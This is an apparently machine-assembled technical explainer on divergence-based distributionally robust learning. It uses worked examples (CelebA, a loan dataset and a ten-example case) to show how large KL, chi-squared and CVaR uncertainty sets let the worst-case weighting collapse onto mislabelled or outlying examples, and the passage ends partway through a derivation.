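# Why divergence-based distributionally robust learning can produce degenerate worst cases when the uncertainty set is large

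## Training against the worst distribution in a divergence ball

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a statistical model to perform acceptably on data that differ from its training data. The trainer defines a set of alternative distributions, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set, rather than the lowest average loss on the training data. The set is often a ball containing every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution, as measured by an f-divergence. If the ball is large, the worst distribution in it can consist almost entirely of a few examples that the model fits badly because they are mislabelled, corrupt or highly unusual.

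### Good on average

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ incurs a loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ on an example with features $x$ and label $y$. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

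Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this procedure assumes the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. A hospital violates that assumption if it trains a diagnostic model on images from one scanner and then switches to a different scanner.

Even when the training and test distributions match, high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a small group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 showed blond men. The ERM model was right on 94.8% of test images overall and on 41.1% in the group where it did worst. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds,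 the two figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. ERM can leave such gaps because a model could misclassify every blond man in the CelebA training set and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

### The worst-case objective

DRO replaces the single average with the worst of many. Write $P$ for the training distribution, $Q$ for an alternative to it, and $\rho$ for the radius of the ball. The objective is

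$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; x, y)],$$

where "sup" can be read as "maximum" and $D_f$ is the f-divergence. Hu and colleagues describe the formula as a game. The learner proposes a model, and an imagined adversary answers with whichever distribution in the ball gives that model the highest expected loss. The adversary moves second, so its choice depends on the model's current mistakes.

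The divergence itself takes two steps to define. $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ if it gives zero probability to everything that has zero probability under $P$. In that case there is a density ratio $r = dQ/dP$, the factor by which $Q$ raises or lowers the weight of each example. It is never negative, and it averages 1 under $P$. The expected loss under $Q$ is then just a weighted average under $P$, $\mathbb{E}_P[r\,\ell]$. An f-divergence puts a price on the weights:

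$$D_f(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(r)], \qquad f \text{ convex},\; f(1)=0.$$

On a training set of $n$ examples, the ratio becomes a list of weights $r_1,\dots,r_n$ with mean 1. The adversary maximises $\frac1n\sum_i r_i\ell_i$ while keeping the divergence $\frac1n\sum_i f(r_i)$ at or below the radius $\rho$. The divergence is zero when every weight is 1, and because $f$ is convex, no other choice of weights can make it negative. At radius zero, the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler balls contain only $P$, so the objective reduces to ERM.

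Three choices of $f$ matter most here.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has $f(t)=t\log t$, with natural logarithms. It equals the average under $Q$ of the logarithm of the density ratio. Some authors use $f(t)=t\log t - t + 1$ instead, which gives the same divergence because the ratio averages 1.

The chi-squared divergence has $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, so it is the variance of the density ratio. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) uses this form. Some papers halve it, including *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018). A radius of 1 in the halved version gives the same ball as a radius of 2 in the full version, which is easy to miss when comparing experiments.

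Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. It fits the same scheme if $f(t)$ is zero up to $t=1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond, so that the adversary can reweight the data in any way that keeps every weight at or below $1/\alpha$. As Duchi and Namkoong note, the distributions that meet this cap are exactly the subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of $P$. If $Q$ makes up a share $\beta\ge\alpha$ of $P$, then $P\ge\beta Q$ everywhere, so no weight exceeds $1/\beta$, which is at most $1/\alpha$. Conversely, if the cap holds, then $P-\alpha Q$ is nowhere negative, and rescaling it gives the distribution of the rest of the population. A small $\alpha$ therefore means a large uncertainty set.

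Four training examples are enough to compare the three.

| Set | $f(t)$ | Weights 2, 2, 0, 0 | Weights 3, 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | $t\log t$ | divergence 0.69 | divergence 0.82 |
| Chi-squared ball | $(t-1)^2$ | divergence 1.00 | divergence 1.50 |
| CVaR | 0 up to $1/\alpha$, then infinite | allowed if $\alpha\le 1/2$ | allowed if $\alpha\le 1/3$ |

Moving weight from the second example to the first raises the chi-squared divergence by half and the KL divergence by about a fifth, so chi-squared penalizes large weights more heavily. Both belong to the Cressie–Read family (KL as a limiting case), whose members grow roughly like $t^k$ for large ratios $t$, with $k=2$ for chi-squared and $k\to1$ for KL.

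### Reweighting and nothing else

Every distribution in such a ball is a reweighting of $P$. Kuhn and colleagues explain that this holds for KL and chi-squared because $f$ grows faster than linearly, so putting any probability where $P$ has none makes the divergence infinite. For functions that grow more slowly, such as the one behind total variation distance, researchers often add absolute continuity as a separate condition. With a finite training set, the adversary can therefore only reweight the examples in it. If CelebA had contained no blond men, the adversary could not have produced one at any radius.

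The other limitation, which matters more for what follows, is that an f-divergence compares $Q$ with $P$ one point at a time and ignores how similar the points are. Shuffling the weights among the training examples leaves the divergence unchanged. If two nearly identical photographs receive weights of 0 and 50, the divergence is the same as if the photographs had nothing in common. The constraint therefore does not favour a coherent group of people over scattered typing errors.

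Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give an example in which an imperfect device records an image with too little contrast. The user wants a ball around the recorded histogram of grey levels that is large enough to include the true histogram. The true histogram lies at a KL divergence of 5.05 from the recorded one, while the histogram of a picture too dark to make out lies at 2.33, so any KL ball that includes the true histogram also includes the dark picture's.

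A Wasserstein ball is defined by a distance that measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. This distance ranks Gao and Kleywegt's two images correctly, giving 30.7 for the true one and 84.0 for the dark one, and distributions in the ball can put probability on points that nobody has observed. Wasserstein balls are harder to compute with, however. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, note that exact reformulations rely on convexity assumptions that deep learning typically violates, and that the usual approximations are often too conservative.

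### Joint and marginal balls

The uncertainty set so far has been a joint ball, in which the adversary can reweight whole examples, features and label together. In a marginal ball, the adversary can change only the distribution of the features, and the distribution of labels given features stays fixed.

Suppose a lender predicts default from applicants' income, debts and employment, and 100 applicants submit nearly identical files. Five of them later default, so a model that gives each applicant a 5% chance of default has the risk exactly right. In a joint ball, the adversary can multiply the weight of the 5 defaulters by 10 and cut the weight of the other 95 to about 0.53. Such files are then as common as before, but half of these applicants default. The model's average cross-entropy loss on them (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome) rises from 0.20 to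 1.52. If these 100 people were the whole data set, the reweighting would have a chi-squared divergence of about 4.3. In a marginal ball, the adversary can make such files more or less common, but it must give all 100 applicants the same weight, so the average loss on them stays at 0.20.

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, contrast the joint adversary, which upweights people with high observed loss, with the marginal adversary, which upweights people with high expected loss. High observed loss may be noise. For CVaR-type sets of equal size, they show that the joint objective is never below the marginal one and is above it unless the features determine the label.

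The marginal ball may still not be the right one. It holds the labels' dependence on the features fixed, which makes sense when human annotators produce the label by looking at the features. Duchi and colleagues think this may be too optimistic where unrecorded factors affect the outcome and vary between groups, as in their example of predicting whether someone will reoffend without knowing their income or where they live. A lender faces the same difficulty if a local factory closes and more applicants default, even though their files look as they did last year. Of the two balls, only the joint one allows for this change in how the labels depend on the features.

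### Where the method came from

Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea of optimizing against the worst distribution to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must decide how much to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Economists reached a similar idea by studying ambiguity, where people do not know the odds. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility, from 1989, people judge each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. Hansen and Sargent later looked for policies that perform well even when the economic model is wrong. According to Rahimian and Mehrotra's *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the approach's present name became standard after Delage and Ye used it.

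Early uncertainty sets fixed moments such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always include implausible ones. Kuhn and colleagues say that this prompted Ben-Tal and co-authors, in 2013, and others to use a ball around the observed data, whose radius the user can shrink. People now criticize divergence balls for the same reason.

Hu and colleagues credit Bagnell, in 2005, and the same work by Ben-Tal with bringing the method into machine learning. The purpose of the radius also changed. As Duchi and Namkoong explain, one line of work in optimisation shrinks the radius in proportion to $1/n$ to allow for sampling error, which falls as the sample size $n$ grows. A trainer who wants protection against a real change in the population keeps the radius fixed however much data arrive.

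### Why it appeals

The main attraction of DRO with a divergence ball is that it needs only the losses, so nobody has to identify the vulnerable group in advance. Duchi and colleagues note that lenders in the United States may not ask applicants about race except to show compliance with anti-discrimination rules, so methods that need race labels often can't be used.

It also comes with a guarantee, which follows directly from the definition. If $R(\theta)$ is the worst-case expected loss of a model over the ball, then

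$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; x, y)] \le R(\theta) \quad \text{for every } Q \text{ in the ball},$$

whether or not anyone had that $Q$ in mind, and training looks for the model with the smallest such bound. Outside the ball there is no promise. Duchi and Namkoong add that for shifts other than the worst one the method need not do better than ERM.

A large uncertainty set can even be the right choice. Duchi and Namkoong give an example in which the data come from several populations, each with the same Gaussian spread around its own centre, and the model has to summarise them all by a single point. ERM chooses the average of the centres, weighted by population size. CVaR training with $\alpha$ shrinking towards zero instead chooses the point whose greatest distance to any centre is smallest. This point is the best answer for the worst-off population, and finding it doesn't require labels for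 which data point came from which population. The method works here because the noise has the same spread in every population, so the most extreme losses come overwhelmingly from the populations that the model serves worst.

This kind of robustness requires more training data. In *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) worked out how many examples a learner needs when success is measured by the worst-case error rate over the ball. If the ball is a chi-squared ball of fixed radius and some available classifier solves the task perfectly, halving an already small permitted error multiplies the required number of examples by about four. In ordinary learning, the factor is about two.

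### The problem

The bound has to hold for every distribution in the ball, including many that no one expects to encounter. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe DRO as lying between two older methods. It reduces to ordinary optimisation of an average when the set contains only the true distribution, and to robust optimisation, which minimises the loss in the single worst outcome, when the set contains every distribution on the possible outcomes. Enlarging a divergence ball moves DRO from the first towards the second. Once the ball contains every distribution on a finite training set, the adversary can put all its weight on the example with the highest loss.

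A lender might widen the ball until it includes a minority group that the current model treats badly. The same ball may then also include a population of applicants with spotless files who defaulted through bad luck, and another made up of clerical errors in the repayment column. If the loss is higher on those, training optimizes for them instead of for the minority group. Sagawa and colleagues warn that divergence balls can produce "overly pessimistic models which optimize for implausible worst-case distributions". The difficulty is making the ball large enough to contain the shifts that matter without letting noise determine the worst case.

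## How the adversary redistributes weight over the data

For the KL ball, the chi-squared ball and CVaR, a short calculation gives the adversary's answer to a model exactly. Hold the model fixed, so that each of the $n$ training examples has a known loss $\ell_i$. The adversary then chooses the weights $r_i$ that solve

$$\max_{r_1,\dots,r_n\ge 0}\; \frac1n\sum_{i} r_i\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_i r_i = 1,\qquad \frac1n\sum_i f(r_i)\le\rho.$$

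Example $i$ ends up with a share $q_i=r_i/n$ of the total weight. Under ERM every share is $1/n$.

### Solving for the weights

Lagrange's method replaces the two constraints with prices. The adversary pays $\mu$ for each unit of weight and $\lambda\ge 0$ for each unit of divergence, and it receives a refund of $\mu+\lambda\rho$ for the amounts the constraints allow. It now maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big[\,r_i\ell_i-\mu r_i-\lambda f(r_i)\,\big]+\mu+\lambda\rho.$$

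Each weight appears in a term of its own, so the adversary can settle the examples one at a time. For example $i$ it maximises $r(\ell_i-\mu)-\lambda f(r)$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f'(r_i)=\frac{\ell_i-\mu}{\lambda},$$

unless the best choice is to stop at $r_i=0$. The slope of a convex function never falls, so a higher loss never means a lower weight. For chi-squared, and for KL in the form $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$, the slope is zero at $t=1$. An example whose loss equals $\mu$ therefore keeps its original weight. Examples above this break-even loss gain weight and examples below it lose weight.

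The best value of each term is $\lambda f^*\big((\ell_i-\mu)/\lambda\big)$, where $f^*(s)=\sup_{t\ge0}\{st-f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. Whatever the prices, the total is at least the true worst-case loss, because any reweighting inside the ball gets back in refunds at least what it pays. The lowest such total equals the worst case:

$$R(\theta)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\;\mu}\Big\{\mu+\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_i\lambda f^*\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\mu}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

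This is the dual of the adversary's problem ("inf" can be read as "minimum"). Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for any positive radius if $f$ is continuous at 1. The dual is useful in training because it replaces the inner maximum with a minimum, so the trainer can minimise over $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ together.

The multiplier $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the radius. If $\lambda=2$, widening the ball by 0.01 raises the worst-case loss by about 0.02. A larger radius gives a smaller $\lambda$, which makes the weights respond more sharply to differences in loss.

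Some practitioners fix $\lambda$ and let the radius vary. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) study this penalised version of the chi-squared problem alongside the constrained one in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The two versions respond differently when the scale of the losses changes during training. If the radius is fixed, doubling every loss also doubles $\lambda$, so the weights stay the same. Doubling the losses with $\lambda$ fixed changes the weights as halving $\lambda$ would, making the worst case more concentrated.

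### The three closed forms

For KL the slope is $f'(r)=\log r$, so $r_i=\exp\big((\ell_i-\mu)/\lambda\big)$. The requirement that the weights average 1 fixes $\mu$, and the shares become

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j\exp(\ell_j/\lambda)},\qquad R(\theta)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\frac1n\sum_i\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)\Big\}.$$

The first formula is a softmax with temperature $\lambda$. Every extra $\lambda$ of loss multiplies an example's weight by $e$, or about 2.7. With cross-entropy loss and $\lambda=1$, the weight is inversely proportional to the probability the model gave to the recorded label.

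For chi-squared the slope is $f'(r)=2(r-1)$, which gives $r_i=1+(\ell_i-\mu)/(2\lambda)$ as long as this is positive, and zero otherwise. Write $\eta=\mu-2\lambda$ for the loss at which the formula reaches zero, and $(x)_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0. Then

$$r_i=\frac{(\ell_i-\eta)_+}{\frac1n\sum_j(\ell_j-\eta)_+},\qquad R(\theta)=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big\}.$$

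Here $\eta$ is a loss threshold. Examples with losses below it get no weight, and above it the weight increases linearly with the loss. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the worst-case objective therefore penalises only losses above the threshold. (Levy and colleagues halve the divergence, so their version has $1+2\rho$ under the root.)

If the radius is small enough that no example reaches zero, the chi-squared solution is simpler still. With $\bar\ell$ for the average loss and $V$ for the variance of the losses,

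$$r_i=1+\sqrt{\rho/V}\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell),\qquad R(\theta)=\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho V}.$$

The trainer is then minimising the average loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) shows that the same holds for smooth f-divergences in general when the ball's radius is close to zero. KL and chi-squared weights are therefore nearly the same in small balls, apart from a rescaling of the radius, and differ noticeably only in larger ones.

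For CVaR, divergence costs the adversary nothing until a weight reaches the cap of $1/\alpha$, so the price $\lambda$ drops out. The adversary gives the full $1/\alpha$ to every example with a loss above some threshold $\eta$ and nothing to those below. The worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data shares all the weight equally, and if $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, the next example in line takes the remainder. The dual is

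$$R(\theta)=\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big\}.$$

The best $\eta$ is a quantile, the loss that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples.

### Ten examples worked through

Suppose a model has ten training examples. Eight are easy, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.1 each. One is hard but correctly labelled, with a loss of 1.0, and one is mislabelled, with a loss of 5.0. These losses mean the model gave the recorded label a probability of about 90% on the easy examples, 37% on the hard one and 0.7% on the mislabelled one. The average loss is 0.68.

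Take KL with $\lambda=2$. The exponentials $\exp(\ell_i/2)$ are 1.051 for each easy example, 1.649 for the hard one and 12.182 for the mislabelled one, and they add up to 22.241. The mislabelled example's share is $12.182/22.241$, or 54.8%. The worst-case expected loss is 2.85, and the radius at which this solution applies is

$$\rho=\frac{2.851}{2}-\log\frac{22.241}{10}=1.425-0.799=0.63.$$

With $\lambda=1$ the same steps give a radius of 1.89 and a share of 92.8%.

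The same radius allows different amounts of reweighting under different divergences, so the table lists chi-squared radii that give the mislabelled example about the same share of the weight as KL does.

| Set | Each easy example | Hard, valid example | Mislabelled example | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.68 |
| KL, $\lambda=2$ ($\rho=0.63$) | 4.7% | 7.4% | 54.8% | 2.85 |
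| KL, $\lambda=1$ ($\rho=1.89$) | 0.7% | 1.7% | 92.8% | 4.66 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho=2.3$ | 4.0% | 13.3% | 54.7% | 2.90 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho=7.7$ | 0% | 7.0% | 93.0% | 4.72 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0% | 50% | 50% | 3.00 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.00 |

In both KL rows the hard, valid example has less weight than it had under ERM, even though its loss is the second highest and ten times that of the easy examples. This is because its loss of 1.0 is below the break-even loss. The break-even loss equals the average loss, 0.68, when the radius is zero, and rises with the radius because of the mislabelled example. It passes 1.0 at a radius of only about 0.09, where the mislabelled example holds about a quarter of the weight, and reaches 1.6 by $\lambda=2$. The hard example's share never exceeds 10.2% at any radius, so a KL ball does almost nothing to focus training on it.

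The hard example fares better under the other two sets. In the chi-squared ball, the break-even loss stays at the average until the first examples reach zero weight, so the hard example gains weight for longer. Its share peaks at 15.5% when the radius is 6.4 and falls below 10% only beyond 7.2, by which point the mislabelled example has 90%. Under CVaR, the hard example gets as much weight as the mislabelled one for any $\alpha$ down to 0.2, because all examples above the threshold count equally. Below 0.2, the cap allows more weight on the mislabelled example, which leaves less for the hard one, and at 0.1 the hard example has no weight.

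The choice of divergence affects how the adversary splits weight among the high-loss examples. But with all three uncertainty sets, the adversary gives the mislabelled example at least as much weight as any other at every radius.

Levy and colleagues explain that the gradient of the worst-case loss is the average of the examples' gradients, weighted by the adversary's weights. In the KL row with $\lambda=1$, the mislabeled example's gradient gets 93% of the weight. Practitioners commonly compute the weights within a small random batch instead of over the whole training set. On average this understates the worst-case loss, but Levy and colleagues found the error negligible in their experiments, even with batches of about ten.

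### Which examples can lose all their weight

Several cells in the table are exactly zero, and none of them is in a KL row. In *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, Love and Bayraksan worked out when the adversary cuts a probability to zero. They study planning problems, where the "examples" are scenarios such as levels of demand, and they call this suppressing a scenario.

The adversary can suppress an example completely only if $f(t)$ has a finite limit as $t$ approaches zero, in which case a large enough ball contains distributions that leave the example out. The limit is 1 for KL and for chi-squared, $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, and 0 for CVaR. It is infinite for the Burg entropy, $f(t)=-\log t+t-1$, which is the KL divergence with $P$ and $Q$ swapped, so every example keeps some weight at any radius. The same is true of chi-squared with $P$ and $Q$ swapped, $f(t)=(t-1)^2/t$.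 Love and Bayraksan call this swapped version the chi-squared distance and use "modified chi-squared" for $f(t)=(t-1)^2$.

How suppression proceeds depends on the slope of $f$ near zero. For chi-squared the slope there is $-2$. Once an example's loss is more than $2\lambda$ below the break-even loss, even a sliver of weight costs the adversary more than it returns. As the radius grows, the threshold climbs past the losses from the bottom, and examples tend to disappear one at a time. (In the table's example the eight easy ones are tied, so they go together, at a radius of 6.4.)

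For KL, the slope of the divergence function tends to minus infinity as an example's weight approaches zero. Giving a little weight to an example that has none therefore reduces the divergence so sharply that the adversary keeps every weight positive as long as $\lambda > 0$. When $\lambda$ reaches zero, all examples lose their weight at once except those with the highest loss. The next section derives the radius at which this happens.

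The difference is smaller in practice than in theory. With $\lambda=0.1$, an easy example in the table would have $e^{-49}$ times the weight of the mislabelled one, which is positive but too small to affect training. Love and Bayraksan note that a computer rounds even smaller values, such as $e^{-800}$, to zero.

An adversary that cannot suppress scenarios can still concentrate its weight. Love and Bayraksan tested six scenarios from an electricity planning problem, setting each radius by the same statistical rule, a nominal 95% confidence region. The chi-squared adversary dropped three scenarios and put 64% of the probability on the highest-cost one. The KL adversary dropped none and put 72% there. The Burg adversary, which cannot drop any, put 78% there. The more steeply $f$ rises for large $t$, the more it limits large weights, and of the three functions the Burg entropy rises most slowly.

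Love and Bayraksan suggest avoiding divergences that can suppress scenarios when the data are high-quality observations, and considering them when the data are poorly sampled or come from opinion. Using these divergences is risky when training labels are noisy. The adversary first removes the examples with the lowest losses, which the model fits well, and it removes a mislabelled example with the highest loss last.

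### Only the loss counts

Features and labels enter these formulas only through the losses. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) describes the worst case as "an adversarial reweighting chosen after the empirical loss vector is observed", and the adversary uses only this vector. Levy and colleagues rewrite the problem in terms of the distribution of the losses, a sorted list of numbers that are not matched to examples.

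In the ten-example calculation, the weights therefore depend only on the losses, not on whether an example is valid or mislabelled. If the valid example had a loss of 5.0 and the mislabelled one a loss of 1.0, they would swap weights. If both had a loss of 5.0, KL with $\lambda=2$ would give each of them 37% of the weight. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) makes the same observation about DRO in general and attributes its poor results on real data to this sensitivity to outliers. Putting more weight on high-loss examples helps badly served groups, but outliers also have high losses.

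The adversary can also give similar examples very different weights. Among the 100 loan applicants with nearly identical files, the model's loss is 3.00 on each defaulter and 0.05 on everyone else. With KL and $\lambda=1$, each defaulter therefore gets 19 times the weight of a non-defaulter. This is the reweighting that raised the default rate from 5% to 50%.

Other researchers give high-loss examples less weight. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) uses the same kind of neighbourhood around the training data but picks the distribution with the lowest expected loss, on the reasoning that high-loss examples are more likely to have wrong labels. Kuhn and colleagues note that many estimators from robust statistics, the branch of statistics concerned with outliers, come from this kind of best-case choice.

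With KL and $\lambda=2$, the best-case weights in the ten-example data set are proportional to $\exp(-\ell_i/2)$. The mislabelled example's share falls to 1%, as intended. The hard, valid example's share also falls, from 10% to 7.3%, because weight moves to the easy examples. In the worst case it falls to almost the same share, 7.4%, but there the weight moves to the mislabelled example.

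## How the radius decides when the worst case collapses

How quickly the worst case collapses as the radius grows depends on the divergence and the number of training examples. If losses have no upper limit, it also depends on how often very high losses occur.

### Small balls penalise variance

In a small chi-squared ball, as the previous section noted, the worst-case loss is $\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho V}$, the average loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of the losses. To see why, write each weight as $r_i=1+u_i$, where the changes $u_i$ average zero. Because the changes cancel out, the adversary's gain over the average loss is

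$$\frac1n\sum_i u_i\ell_i=\frac1n\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell).$$

In a chi-squared ball, the mean square of the changes is at most $\rho$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an average of products is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

$$\frac1n\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\;\le\;\Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^2\Big)^{1/2}\sqrt{V}\;\le\;\sqrt{\rho V}.$$

Weight changes proportional to $\ell_i-\bar\ell$ reach this limit, as long as no weight falls below zero. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use this argument to show that the formula is exact when, in the notation used here, $\rho\le V/(\bar\ell-\ell_{\min})^2$, where $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss. At larger radii $\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho V}$ is still an upper bound, because the inequality does not require positive weights. The bound is also fairly tight in small balls, since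 the worst case exceeds the average by at least $\sqrt{\rho V}-M\rho$ if all losses lie in an interval of length $M$.

For other smooth divergences the radius has to be rescaled. With $f$ in the form that has slope zero at 1, a Taylor expansion gives $f(1+u)\approx\frac12 f''(1)u^2$, so a small ball of radius $\rho$ is nearly a chi-squared ball of radius $2\rho/f''(1)$, and

$$R(\theta)=\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho V}{f''(1)}}+\text{terms smaller than }\sqrt\rho.$$

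Kuhn and colleagues prove this for bounded losses. The second derivative of the divergence's generating function at 1 is 2 for chi-squared and 1 for KL, so a small KL ball acts like a chi-squared ball with twice the radius.

The square root appears because doubling every change in weight doubles the increase in expected loss but quadruples the divergence. A chi-squared radius of 0.01 therefore already raises the worst-case expected loss by a tenth of the losses' standard deviation.

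The losses in the ten-example data set from the previous section have a variance of 2.15. For the KL ball of radius 0.63, the formula predicts a worst-case loss of 2.32, but the true value is 2.85, because the expansion omits the skew that the mislabelled example creates. For chi-squared, the formula is exact up to a radius of 6.4, where the mislabelled example holds 84% of the weight. A variance penalty is therefore mild only when the radius is small.

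A small radius does not have this effect with every f-divergence. Total variation uses $f(t)=|t-1|$, which has a kink at 1 and so no second derivative there. Gotoh and colleagues show that in a small total variation ball, the adversary moves probability from the lowest-loss example to the highest-loss one. The penalty is $\rho/2$ times the gap between those two losses, so the single worst example matters even when the radius is small. With CVaR at $\alpha$ just below 1, the adversary does nearly the opposite, taking weight from the lowest-loss examples and raising the weights of all the others in the same proportion.

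Duchi and Namkoong recommend small chi-squared balls partly because they make variance easier to control. Adding the standard deviation to the average loss usually creates a non-convex problem with several local minima, even if the loss is convex. The worst-case loss stays convex because it is a maximum of convex functions. In their classification experiments, minimizing it improved accuracy on rare classes and slightly reduced accuracy on common ones.

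### Sampling error and real shift

The average loss on $n$ independent examples typically differs from the true expected loss by about $\sqrt{V/n}$. The small-ball penalty scales the same way if the radius is proportional to $1/n$. For example, a KL radius of $1.92/n$ gives a penalty of $\sqrt{3.84\,V/n}$, or 1.96 standard errors. The worst-case loss is then roughly the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the expected loss.

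A ball must be larger to contain the whole true distribution than to bound only its expected loss, but its radius shrinks at the same rate. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) traces one standard choice of radius to a limit theorem for data in $K$ categories. As the sample size $n$ grows, the distribution of $2n$ times the KL divergence between the observed and true frequencies approaches a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. With ten categories and 95% coverage, the radius is about $8.5/n$.

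Balls like these cannot collapse. An adversary that wants to raise one example as far as possible in a chi-squared ball lowers all the others equally, and the favoured example then reaches a weight of

$$1+\sqrt{\rho(n-1)}.$$

If $\rho=c/n$, an example's weight can grow by a factor of less than $1+\sqrt c$, however many examples there are. With $c=3.84$, this factor is less than 3, so in a set of 1,000 examples, no example can have more than 0.3% of the total weight.

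Protecting against a real shift takes a much larger radius than the confidence interval, which needs only 0.0019 with 1,000 examples. If a group making up 10% of today's applicants could make up all of next year's, a KL ball needs a radius of 2.3 to cover the shift, regardless of how many applicants the lender has on file.

### The thresholds

To find the radius at which collapse becomes possible, suppose that the adversary spreads all its weight evenly over a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. Each example in that fraction has weight $1/\alpha$ and every other example has weight 0. The divergences are

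$$\text{KL: }\;\alpha\cdot\frac1\alpha\log\frac1\alpha=\log\frac1\alpha,\qquad \text{chi-squared: }\;\alpha\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)^2+(1-\alpha)=\frac1\alpha-1.$$

Because $f$ is convex, spreading the weight unevenly over the same examples would increase the divergence. These are therefore the smallest radii at which all the weight can fall on a group of that size.

Putting all the weight on a single training example is the case $\alpha=1/n$, which gives a divergence from $P$ of $\log n$ for KL and $n-1$ for chi-squared. In the ten-example data set, these values are 2.30 and 9. No other reweighting of the data is further from $P$, so once the radius reaches this value, the ball contains every reweighting and the worst-case objective is the maximum loss. If $m$ examples tie for the highest loss, the objective reaches that maximum earlier, at $\log(n/m)$ for KL or $n/m-1$ for chi-squared. For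 KL, the multiplier $\lambda$ falls to zero at this radius.

| All the weight on | KL radius | Chi-squared radius | Examples if $n=1{,}000$ | Examples if $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the data | 2.30 | 9 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1% of the data | 4.61 | 99 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% of the data | 6.91 | 999 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One example in 1,000 | 6.91 | 999 | 1 | – |
| One example in 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 999,999 | – | 1 |

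The KL thresholds lie close together. With a million examples, the smallest KL radius that lets the worst case focus on a single example is six times the smallest that lets it focus on a tenth of the data. For chi-squared, the ratio is about 111,000. A trainer who tries KL radii of 1, 10 and 100 would therefore skip most of the useful range and reach the maximum loss by the third.

The worst case can concentrate at radii well below the threshold. A ball large enough to include every half of the data also includes distributions that put part of their weight on a much smaller group. In the ten-example data set, the worst half has an average loss of 1.26. The smallest KL ball that includes every half has a radius of $\log 2$, or 0.69, and a worst-case loss of 2.98. The corresponding chi-squared ball has a radius of 1 and a worst-case loss of 2.14. Only CVaR matches the worst half exactly, because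 it caps each weight separately. Duchi and Namkoong say the precise link between a divergence radius and a subpopulation size is challenging to establish.

### The worst-case error rate of a fixed classifier

The effect of the radius is easiest to see with a loss that equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Expected loss is then the error rate. Suppose that a fixed classifier has an error rate of $p$ under $P$. All its mistakes have the same loss, so the adversary raises them by the same factor, and the only remaining choice is the new error rate $q$. The mistakes have weight $q/p$ and the correct predictions have weight $(1-q)/(1-p)$. In a KL ball, the worst-case error rate is the larger solution of

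$$q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}=\rho,$$

until the radius reaches $\log(1/p)$, where $q=1$. In a chi-squared ball,

$$q=p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

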